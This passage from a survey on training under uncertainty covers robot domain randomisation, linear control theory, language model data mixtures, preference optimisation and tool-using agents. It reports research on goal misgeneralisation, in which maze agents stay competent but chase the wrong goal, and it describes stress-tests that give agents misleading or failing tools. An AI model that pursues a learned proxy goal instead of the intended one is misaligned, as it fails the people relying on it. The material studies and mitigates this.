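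The policy has to slow down everywhere because it cannot detect how slippery the track is. Czechmanowski and colleagues point out that their policy had no memory it could use to work this out. The walking robots that He and Xu describe do have a memory, so they can estimate the properties of the ground from their recent movements and adapt within a fraction of a second. A car with that ability could take the fast line whenever friction was normal, so training it on a wide range of friction would reduce its speed less.

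Better measurement also reduces the need for caution. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) advises builders of fast or precise robots to identify the important dynamics first, then randomise only around the remaining uncertainty. In *PIN-WM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this for robots that push and flip objects. They estimate friction, mass and bounciness from a few random pushes, then train on variations around those estimates. Their policies succeeded in 75 per cent of real pushing trials and 65 per cent of real flipping trials.

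The race car results suggest how much accurate modelling matters. The policy that Czechmanowski and colleagues preferred, which randomised only friction, with a standard deviation of 0.02, averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, compared with 5.94 for an expert human driver. A policy trained without a model of the delays in the steering and motor averaged 6.79. A conventional controller that planned ahead with the single fitted model and no randomisation averaged 5.80 seconds and strayed off the track less than half as much as the preferred policy. Trusting the estimate was therefore a reasonable strategy here, though the two controllers differ in more than randomisation.

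Builders can also train more cautiously than they would by averaging over simulated systems. Some train on the CVaR over those systems, and others add an adversary that pushes the robot off balance. According to He and Xu, such conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure is expensive, but needlessly lowers performance otherwise.

### Three controllers for an uncertain system

Linear control is simple enough for mathematicians to work out how much caution a given amount of data justifies. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems of the form

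xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state of the machine (its position and speed, say), u is the control input and w is random noise. The controller sets u = Kx, and its cost is the long-run average of a penalty on large states plus a penalty on large inputs. If the builder knows A and B, a standard formula gives the best K, called the linear quadratic regulator.

The builder in this problem does not know A and B. Instead, they run N experiments with random inputs and estimate both matrices by least squares. The same data give a confidence region, an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true system with high probability. Its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways of using this information:

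- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth and computes the best controller for it.
- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems spread evenly through the confidence region.
- Robust control minimises the largest regret over the confidence region, where regret is the cost above that of the best controller for each system.

Robust control traditionally minimises the largest cost. Fujinami and colleagues use regret instead because it simplifies the analysis, so they compare a best guess, a spread-out guess and the minimax-regret rule.

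### A system with one unknown number

Their simplest example has a single state and a single unknown. The true system is

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05 xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

so without control, any deviation grows by 5 per cent a step. The penalty is x² + 1000u², which makes control expensive and favours doing as little as possible. The builder knows that b = 1 but has to estimate a, whose true value is 1.05.

With u = kx, the state is multiplied by a + k at each step. If a + k lies between −1 and 1 and the noise has variance 1, the state settles down to a variance of 1/(1 − (a + k)²), so the average cost per step is

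(1 + 1000k²) / (1 − (a + k)²).

If a + k is outside that range, the state grows without limit and so does the cost.

Suppose the estimate of a is 1.01, which is less than 4 per cent too low. The best controller for that value has a gain k of −0.0424. It would work well if the estimate were right, but on the true system a + k is about 1.008, so deviations double roughly every 90 steps. The next table applies the cost formula to controllers designed for other values of a.

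| Value of a the controller is designed for | Gain k | a + k on the true system | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.042 | 1.008 | unlimited |
| 1.05 (the truth) | −0.106 | 0.944 | 112 |
| 1.10 | −0.195 | 0.855 | 145 |
| 1.80 | −1.245 | −0.195 | 1,611 |

Designing for a value of a that is 0.04 too low makes the system unstable, while designing for one 0.04 too high (1.09) raises the cost to about 136, which is 21 per cent above the optimum. A builder who is unsure of a should therefore err on the high side. But designing for 1.8 raises the cost to 14 times the optimum, because the controller corrects deviations much more forcefully than necessary.

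Suppose the estimate is 1.01 and the data are consistent with values from 0.96 to 1.06 (an invented range). The cost formula gives these results for each strategy and, for comparison, the traditional worst-case rule.

| Strategy | Gain k | Cost if a is 1.05 | Cost if a is 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | −0.042 | unlimited | 44 |
| Lowest average cost over the range | −0.082 | 123 | 56 |
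| Lowest worst-case regret | −0.088 | 117 | 58 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | −0.124 | 115 | 76 |
| Best possible | – | 112 | 44 |

Each of the three cautious strategies keeps the true system stable. Averaging is cautious here because an unstable system has unlimited cost, so any controller that fails on an appreciable part of the range has an unlimited average cost and is ruled out. If the estimate was right all along, caution raises the cost from 44 to 56 with averaging and to 76 with the traditional worst-case rule (last column).

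### How much data each controller needs

Fujinami and colleagues prove an upper limit on each controller's excess cost, which is its cost on the true system minus the lowest possible cost. Each limit holds only once the number of experiments, N, passes a threshold called the burn-in time. The limits below omit constants and terms that all three share.

| Controller | Excess cost for large N | Burn-in grows with |
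|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹) / N | P¹⁰ |
| Domain randomisation | tr(HF⁻¹) / N | P¹¹ × max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d × ‖HF⁻¹‖ / N | the larger of P⁴ and 1/r² |

F measures how much information one experiment provides about the unknown parameters, and H measures how steeply the cost rises when the builder gets them wrong. P measures how hard the system is to control, and in the example with one unknown it equals the lowest possible cost, 112. The number of unknown parameters is d. The radius r is how far a set of systems can extend from the true system while the best controller for one member still stabilises them all.

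All three excess costs shrink in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many experiments reduce them tenfold. Earlier analyses of robust control had shown only a 1/√N rate, which requires a hundred times as many experiments for the same reduction. The strategies differ in the factor that multiplies 1/N. For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, it is the trace, tr(HF⁻¹), which adds up the contributions of errors in all directions. Robust control's factor is the largest contribution multiplied by the number of directions. With ten unknown parameters, one contributing 10 and the others 1 each, the trace is 19 and robust control's factor is 100. No method can improve on the trace by more than a constant factor, so certainty equivalence and domain randomisation are both efficient. Robust control may be too, since nobody has proved that its higher factor is unavoidable, though Fujinami and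 colleagues suspect that it is.

Domain randomisation reaches the efficient rate only if the builder narrows the range of simulated systems as data accumulate. The upper bound on its excess cost includes a term proportional to the variance of the simulated parameters. If that variance stays fixed, so does the term, however many experiments the builder runs. Spreading the simulated systems evenly over the confidence region achieves the efficient rate, because the region shrinks quickly enough as data accumulate.

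The burn-in times favour robust control. In the example with one unknown, P¹⁰ is about 3 × 10²⁰ and P⁴ about 1.6 × 10⁸. A general theorem guarantees a radius r of only 2 × 10⁻¹³ for that system, but Fujinami and colleagues show that r can be 0.75. For any set of values of a between 0.3 and 1.8, the controller designed for the largest value stabilises the system at all of them. The burn-in times are sufficient for the results to hold but probably far longer than necessary, so a builder can use them to compare the methods but not to plan experiments.

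To check the predictions, Fujinami and colleagues simulated a three-state system with 500 random seeds, again penalising control a thousand times as heavily as deviation. Robust control needed the fewest experiments to stabilise the system and certainty equivalence needed the most, with domain randomisation in between, as they had conjectured. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence, and both did better than robust control when data was plentiful.

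The early advantage of domain randomisation is unproven. Its proven burn-in time is longer than certainty equivalence's, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a controller that has a low average cost over a wide region but does very badly near the true system. But the advantage appeared again in a test on a simulated pendulum of unknown mass, length and gravity. Across 100 seeds, averaging over 15 sampled pendulums beat trusting the estimate when data were scarce, and both methods improved at the same rate once data were plentiful. The test left out robust control, which is much harder to compute for nonlinear systems.

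Averaging also has computational difficulties. The natural method is gradient descent on the average cost of a sample of systems, but the cost is infinite for any system that the current controller fails to stabilise. In their first paper, Fujinami and colleagues skip those systems at each step. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent reaches the best controller for the sample if it starts from a controller that stabilises every system in the sample, and gives a way to find such a starting point. The proof requires the systems to be very similar. In the example with one unknown, the values of a could differ by only about 10⁻¹⁷. Gradient descent evidently works over much wider ranges, but the theory does not yet explain why.

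All these results assume that the true system is linear and that the confidence region contains it. Robot builders, however, often use domain randomisation because they know their simulator leaves something out. Fujinami and colleagues call this case an open problem, and the slow laps of the race car trained without steering delays suggest that random variation is a poor substitute for the missing part.

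### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Averaging protects the linear system because a single unstable case makes the average infinite. Most rewards are bounded, however, so an average can hide a complete failure in a rare environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where this matters: goal misgeneralisation, in which agents remain competent after deployment but pursue the wrong goal.

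The main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much reward as "go to the cheese". After deployment, the cheese may be anywhere. A mouse that learned the first rule looks fully trained as long as the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse will still find its way through mazes it has never seen, but it will run to an empty corner.

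Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each version of the environment, such as one maze layout, a level. Only a level with the cheese outside the corner can reveal the mistake, because when the cheese is in the corner, every policy that pursues the corner perfectly also pursues the cheese perfectly. The question is how common these revealing levels must be in training.

In an invented mix of levels, the cheese is in the corner in 81 per cent, elsewhere in 1 per cent, and walled off from the mouse in 18 per cent. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese.

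| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled off | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The policies with the right and wrong goals have nearly the same average return, and all three policies have the same lowest return. Only the highest regret clearly separates "go to the cheese" from the other two.

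### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove formal versions of the first and last of these observations. They assume that training finds a policy whose score is within a small distance ε of the best possible score, but not necessarily the best policy.

The first theorem is about average return, which domain randomisation maximises. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and call a level revealing if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best true return on that level. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β their share in deployment. If α is no larger than ε, some policy is within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best true return.

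The proof constructs such a policy by making it pursue the wrong goal on every level. The policy loses nothing under the true goal on levels that reveal nothing, and at most 1 on each revealing level. Revealing levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, if α is 1 per cent, β is 100 per cent and C is 0.8, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.8 in deployment.

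The theorem shows only that such a policy would appear well trained. Whether training produces that policy or the right one depends on which goal the network can learn more easily.

By the second theorem, if a policy's highest expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels there. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

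The regret rule has disadvantages too. A policy can get within 0.01 of the best average by doing well in nearly all common levels, but it must do well in every level to get within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret. For the same amount of training, the gap ε is therefore likely to be much larger under the regret rule. If the policy cannot see everything about the level, even the best available policy has some worst-case regret, and the regret rule's guarantee weakens by that amount. The guarantee also covers only levels in the set the builder specified, and the reward must be correct in all of them.

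### Three grid worlds

In practice, nobody can compute the level with the highest regret, so builders use an adversary that searches for it during training. Researchers call this regret-based environment design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions against domain randomisation:

- Prioritised level replay draws random levels, estimates the current policy's regret in each, and keeps a stock of the highest-scoring ones to train on.
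- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels it trains on, such as moving a wall, and keeps the changed levels if their estimated regret is high.

Both methods have to estimate regret, which requires estimating the best return achievable in each level. The standard estimate is the highest return the agent has earned in that level so far. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also computed the true best return with a graph algorithm, which is possible only in small worlds like these.

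They used three worlds, all mazes on a small grid:

| World | True goal | Tempting wrong goal | Levels that reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

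The share of revealing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with runs at 0 and 100 per cent for reference. Each policy trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million if the levels had keys and chests, and was then tested on 256 revealing levels.

Policies trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal when revealing levels made up less than about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key worlds, or less than about 1 per cent in the dish world. These policies could navigate and did well on ordinary levels, but on revealing ones they went for the corner, the dish or the extra keys.

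The adversaries needed far fewer revealing levels in most cases. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. It did so by finding the rare revealing levels, where a policy with the wrong goal has high regret, and filling its stock with variations on them.

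This kind of adversary has to encounter a revealing level first. When training included none, both methods failed in their standard form. ACCEL succeeded when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its changes move the cheese, because it could then create revealing levels itself. Regret-based training therefore still requires a simulator that can produce the situations that matter, but the builder doesn't have to know which ones they are.

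Bad regret estimates caused the clearest failure. In the key world, ACCEL with the standard estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation. Revealing levels there contain few chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance. The highest return so far is then well below the best achievable, so the estimated regret is too low and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL made this worse by multiplying the levels it selected instead. A poor reference model can make regret look small in supervised learning in the same way.

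Longer training could in principle make domain randomisation work, because it brings more encounters with rare levels. In the dish world, with one revealing level in a thousand, domain randomisation gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. With even fewer revealing levels, 1,500 million steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per step, because the adversary has to try out levels before choosing them, but it still took less time overall.

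The exact thresholds reflect these particular worlds more than agents in general. In the dish world, the network's input marked the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. With one layer for each, all methods were fairly robust even when revealing levels were rare. Extra layers hurt domain randomisation a lot and the regret-based methods much less. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some policies trained by adversaries also failed when it was on particular squares.

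### Why maximising the worst-case return can also fail

Training for the level with the lowest return does not reliably expose a mouse that runs to an empty corner, because some levels give every mouse a return of zero. If the cheese is walled off, a mouse earns nothing whether it heads for the corner, heads for the cheese or stands still. An adversary looking for low returns has no reason to prefer a level where the mouse could reach the cheese but runs to an empty corner, since that return is also zero. Because no policy can raise the lowest return above zero, every policy is optimal under the worst-case rule.

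Impossible levels are an extreme version of the hospital with the old scanner. In a milder case, the best achievable return is 0.2 in the hardest level and 0.9 in all the others, and a policy that earns 0.2 everywhere is optimal under the worst-case rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be optimal for the worst case while earning only enough in every other level to stay above the return in the hardest one.

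They changed the adversaries to seek low return instead of high regret and trained agents in the corner and key worlds. The resulting policies failed on ordinary levels as well as revealing ones, a worse result than the theorem requires. In the corner world, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's stock under most training mixes, compared with 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes it drew from. The agent therefore seldom earned the reward it needed to learn.

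## How are language models prepared for uses nobody can foresee?

People use the same language model to draft contracts, fix code and practise Spanish. Its builders cannot list such uses in advance, let alone simulate them, but they still have to choose what text to train on, whose preferences to follow and which failures to prepare for. Early methods used worst-case reasoning to choose the training text. Later methods chose text to suit a set of sample tasks, and in published comparisons this best-guess approach has done slightly better, even on tasks outside the set. There is much less evidence about the later stages of training.

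### Worst-case mixing

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The usual measure of success is perplexity. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed that adding training text can make a language model worse. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, which rose to 43 when news made up 90 per cent of the training text. The model still had the same 500,000 review sentences to learn from, but ordinary training favoured the more common kind of text.

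Oren and colleagues' remedy was CVaR, but applying it to single sentences failed badly, with a perplexity above 80, because the adversary chose the hardest sentences, which in a large collection are often garbled. They therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics automatically and let the adversary change only the topics' shares.

They also had to change the loss. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so an adversary that looks for high loss puts nearly all its weight on news. So they subtracted an estimate of each topic's lowest achievable loss, which turns the objective into a form of regret. The estimate came from a crude model that predicts each word from the one before it, which was good enough because only the differences between topics matter.

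When the training text was 10 per cent reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, undoing about half of the damage. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the training text was all reviews, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied the idea to much larger models. Their method uses two small models to choose the mixture for a big one:

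1. Train a small reference model on some default mixture of domains, such as web pages, books and code.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, where each domain's loss is its excess over the reference model's loss. Record the average weight each domain receives.
3. Set both small models aside and train the large model in the ordinary way on text mixed in those proportions.

Training the large model therefore minimises the average loss over one fixed mixture of domains, and worst-case reasoning is used only to choose that mixture. The excess loss only approximates regret, because it is measured against the same reference model for every domain.

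Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, which has 22 domains. They used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of training data for a model with 8 billion, which added 8 per cent to the computation needed for training. Compared with the default mixture, the share of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent, while the share of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. Average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, rose by 6.5 percentage points. The model took 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that the default mixture gave after 200,000.

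Perplexity improved in every domain, even those that had been cut to almost nothing in the training mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that training on the domains in between improves performance on the others. The domain weights were less stable, and when the reference and proxy models had 1 billion parameters, most of the added weight went to a different web collection.

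The most impressive result came from another dataset, which has eight domains. Its creators had tuned the mixture of domains on the same tasks that Xie and colleagues used for testing. DoReMi used no information about those tasks, but after two rounds its mixture performed about as well as the tuned one.

### Fitting the mixture to chosen tasks

The alternative is to pick some tasks, treat them as a sample of future uses, and look for the mixture of training data that does best on them. Training a large model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so builders predict the results instead. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression from mixture weights to performance, and trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. RegMix originally aimed for low loss on a single training domain,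 which is also a guess about future uses, though a less direct one.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, chose their mixture of training text directly for its results on three sets of questions about common sense and elementary science. They grouped web documents by meaning and tried 112 mixtures of the groups in three rounds, with each new round concentrating on the more promising ones. They then trained partly trained models on another 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chosen proportions.

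Two other studies kept some tasks out of the tuning. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained one small model per domain and blended the models' predictions to estimate how well each mixture would perform. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, estimated how much each kind of text helped a set of validation tasks and adjusted the mixture during training. The table gives average percentage accuracy on tasks outside the tuning set for models with about 1 billion parameters. The simple mixtures are random selection for CLIMB, shares proportional to size for the data experts, and a hand-set mixture for TiKMiX.

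| Task-fitted method | Outside tasks | Simple mixture | DoReMi | RegMix | Task-fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 3 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Data experts | 10 | 37.0 | 36.4 | – | 38.3 |
| TiKMiX | 4 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 48.1 | 49.6 |

The task-fitted mixtures beat DoReMi by 1 to 2 points each time, while RegMix and DoReMi scored about the same. CLIMB kept almost all of its lead on tasks it wasn't tuned to, beating DoReMi by 1.2 points on those and by 1.3 on the tasks it was tuned to. Even a guess based on one task can be useful. In *MixMin* (2025), which tested this on models with 410 million parameters, mixtures fitted to a single set of questions matched or beat simple mixtures on average across tasks.

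This evidence is limited. In each study, the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, and Belenki and colleagues took DoReMi's weights from another paper instead of computing them for their own set-up. More importantly, the outside tasks were similar to the tuning tasks. CLIMB, for example, was tuned on the easy half of a set of school science questions and tested on the hard half. These results show that a guess can be somewhat wrong and still help, but they provide little evidence about uses that nobody had in mind.

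Perplexity hints at how much worse a task-fitted mixture might do on such uses. Belenki and colleagues' task-fitted mixture had an average perplexity of 10.44 on the seven domains of their training text, compared with 8.16 for DoReMi. Those domains include computer code and scientific papers, which none of the ten outside tasks involved. DoReMi also had the lowest perplexity of the mixtures Diao and colleagues compared at this size, on both of their test texts. Worst-case mixing seems to have achieved its aim of predicting every kind of text reasonably well, but high benchmark scores depended on something else.

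The mixture that Belenki and colleagues fitted to average loss on the training domains had the best perplexity of all, at 8.04, but the worst accuracy, at 35.2 per cent. Fitting a mixture to both the tasks and the training domains was a better compromise. It gave a perplexity of 9.26 and the 38.3 per cent accuracy in the table, so adding the training domains as a hedge did not lower accuracy on the outside tasks.

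Comparisons from 2026 have not settled the matter. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that, with a model of 3 billion parameters, DoReMi scored 0.45 points higher than an unoptimised mixture on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a method that adjusts the mixture during training scored 0.79 points higher. Neither gain means much, because DoReMi's score was 25.62 per cent and guessing among four answers gives 25. *FastMix* (2026) reports averages over 14 tasks of 48.2 per cent for its own method, 47.5 for CLIMB and 47.2 for RegMix, but does not include DoReMi in the comparison.

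Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how a guess works in a real project. They chose mixtures for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For mixture weights p, they minimise

(average predicted loss over 52 tasks) + λ × KL(p, p₀),

where p₀ is the mixture proportional to the size of each domain and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also limit how often any text may repeat, because a mixture that asks for 40 per cent code from a collection with 5 per cent would use the same code eight times.

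The penalty pulls the mixture back towards the source. Removing it (λ = 0) gave the lowest predicted loss, but models trained on the resulting mixture did worse than with λ = 0.05. It is a mistake to trust the predictions completely, because they come from models with 30 million parameters and are imperfect. The penalty has much the same effect as tempering importance weights. It protects against errors in the predictions but not against a poor choice of tasks, since these tests used the same 52 tasks to guide the mixture and to measure the result.

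A builder can also guess which tasks a model will face and then guard against the worst case among them. *GRAPE* (2025) applies group DRO to a list of target tasks, so that training favours whichever task is improving most slowly. In *DUET* (2025), the builder cannot see the deployment data but gets a score for each model and uses it to adjust the training mixture.

### The prompt mix as a guess about users

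After pre-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. The mix of prompts they use for this training is a guess about who will use the model and for what.

The report on *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how its builders made this guess. They began with 100,000 examples drawn almost evenly from the available types of prompt, tested the effect of removing or adding each type, and then chose by hand a mix that performed better than the even one. They had also decided early on to cap prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, at 35 per cent. A footnote gives the reason: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." The cap limited what was probably the closest thing they had to a sample of actual use.

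Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how much a wrong guess about users matters. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on WildChat prompts from one period, place or group of users. They then tested each model on prompts from a different period, place or group, and compared its responses with those of a model trained on prompts like the test prompts. Another language model judged which response was better.

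The mismatched model lost 73 per cent of these contests on average. When the mismatch was between groups of users, defined by when they had joined and how often they sent prompts, it lost 88 per cent. Time mattered less in the study's example, where a model trained on the first four months of data lost 53 per cent of contests on prompts from month 7, won about 30 per cent and tied the rest. These figures measure lost contests rather than drops in accuracy, and a small but consistent difference in quality would be enough to lose most contests. They do show that prompts from one set of users are a poor substitute for prompts from another. The study did not test whether a broader mix or worst-case training would have helped.

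### Training for the worst-served group

Users also disagree about what a good answer is. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted group DRO to this problem. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses where a person preferred response a to response b. For prompt x, the loss on one pair is

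−log σ( β × [ log π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) − log π(b|x)/π₀(b|x) ] ),

where π gives the model's probability for a response, π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a probability. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response relatively more likely. Standard training averages this loss over all pairs. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the average loss of the worst group instead.

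Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer short answers, 10 per cent prefer long ones, and the model's input does not show which a given person prefers. Let p be the probability the model assigns to a person preferring the short answer.

| Objective | p | Loss, majority | Loss, minority | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Worst group | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

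The worst-case rule treats both groups equally by leaving the model with no preference, which doubles the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the person's group to the prompt, so that one model can answer each group differently. Worst-group training is then more useful, because it focuses training on groups with little data or preferences that are hard to learn.

On survey data about opinions in different countries, their method significantly improved results for the worst-served groups, narrowed the gaps between groups and predicted preferences more accurately than standard training. They concede that it may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version between optimizing for the average and optimizing for the worst case.

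Worst-group training can also fail the people it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines a related method, MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. The minority got worse responses as its share of the data shrank. A likely reason is that a few examples give a poor estimate of what a group wants, and giving that estimate more weight doesn't make it more accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning features that all groups share, so that data from large groups can help small ones.

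Other work changes the candidate set. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that people's rankings may be wrong and trains against the most damaging reordering. Five responses have 120 possible orders, but the worst is the reverse of the current model's ranking, so training doesn't have to search for it. This training largely maintained performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones. It doesn't address groups that sincerely disagree. *TPO* (2026) is designed more broadly for changes in user populations and deployment environments.

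### Agents whose tools misbehave

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Here builders can name many of the things that go wrong, because users of agent software report them. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected 22 such problems from bug reports and earlier studies and applied them to 199 tasks, which gave 3,522 disturbed versions. The problems fall into four kinds:

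- Noisy text, such as typing errors in the request or a reworded tool description.
- Distracting tools, such as a second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters.
- Misleading labels, such as a tool with "Budget" in its name whose description gives a higher cost.
- Failing interfaces, where the agent's first call returns a time-out or another error and the agent has to try again.

In tests of 21 models, noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, distracting tools mostly by 10 to 20, failing interfaces by about 30 and misleading labels by about 40. Larger models did better on clean tasks but were not reliably more robust. In one family, accuracy on clean tasks rose from 71.4 to 77.9 per cent between 8 and 32 billion parameters, while the drop under misleading labels grew from 42.9 to 50.9 points. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.9 per cent on clean tasks and 50.2 on disturbed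 ones. A model with 14 billion parameters had the best score on disturbed tasks, 52.9 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation. They took an existing method for training tool-using agents by reinforcement learning and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones, spread evenly over 16 of the 22 problems. They left out the six interface failures, which happen while a tool is running and cannot be written into a fixed example. The table compares the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, given as percentage accuracy.

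| Test tasks | Trained on clean examples | Trained on disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Noisy text | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Distracting tools | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading labels | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Failing interfaces | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| All disturbed tasks | 40.4 | 46.3 |

Unlike the race car, this agent did not get worse under normal conditions, although a drop of several points could go undetected with only 199 clean tasks. The difference may be that an agent can read tool descriptions and error messages, whereas the car could not sense how slippery the track was.

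The improvement on failing interfaces is the most interesting result, because the training included no failing interfaces. The agent trained on clean examples stopped without a second call in 380 of the 1,194 tasks with failing interfaces, and made a wrong call in 428. After randomised training, these figures were about 240 and 460. The agent tried again more often, and some of the extra attempts succeeded.

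Transfer of this kind has limits. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on noisy text and distracting tools, accuracy under misleading labels rose from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. Including misleading labels in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3 per cent. Training on the other problems therefore achieved a little over a third of this gain, and the rest depended on someone anticipating misleading labels.

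The type of training mattered even more than the examples. A model of the same size trained to imitate clean examples, without trial and error, scored 59.8 per cent on clean tasks but 26.7 per cent on disturbed ones. It almost never recovered from a failed call.

### What remains untested on large models

The comparisons of data mixtures mostly used models with about 1 billion parameters, and the agent training used one with 3 billion. The results may not carry over to today's leading models, which are far more capable. Reweighting loses its effect once a network fits every training example, but mixtures probably still matter for large language models because they see most of their text only a few times. It is unknown whether a mixture fitted to tasks would keep its small lead over a worst-case one at that scale, or how either would do on uses that differ sharply from school science questions.

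The gap is wider for agents because Zhou and colleagues tested single requests, while current agents can work for hours and make hundreds of calls. Errors have more time to accumulate, but the agent also has more chances to notice them. Zhou and colleagues' training method averages over the 16 problems. They did not compare it with training that concentrates on the problem where the agent has the most to gain, which worked in the maze experiments when revealing levels were rare.

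## Which strategy suits which situation?

A builder who knows the target environment well and can fix mistakes quickly should usually prepare for their best guess. One who faces an opponent or an irreversible failure should prepare for the worst case in a carefully limited set of possible environments. Most builders are somewhere in between, and their choice depends on consequences and probabilities that they can often estimate at least roughly. They can also test the choice before deployment, although tests on old data can't determine how much caution an unfamiliar environment requires.

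### What the choice depends on

The choice usually depends most on what the builder knows about the target, because caution reduces accuracy and helps only against possibilities the builder can't rule out. Even knowing only the direction of a shift can favour satisficing over DRO, though Li and colleagues add that DRO may do better if that direction is the most damaging one. Complete ignorance doesn't justify worst-case training, because the builder needs some knowledge to draw up a candidate set.

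An opponent who can study the model makes rare failures common. Suppose a spam filter misses one in 10,000 of the messages a spammer could write. It would stop nearly all spam written at random, but a spammer who tries 10,000 variants has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that gets through, and can then send it to everybody. The average error rate is a poor measure of such a filter, so the builder should train it against whatever spammers can do.

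Some failures are permanent. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Averaging can account for such failures in principle, since an expected loss can include the full harm of a crash. In practice, though, builders seldom have data on failures that would end the whole project, and they can't learn from the first one.

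How likely a bad environment must be to justify preparing for it depends on how much loss caution adds in ordinary use and how much it prevents in the bad environment. If caution adds little loss in ordinary use and prevents an enormous one in the bad environment, even a small probability is enough.

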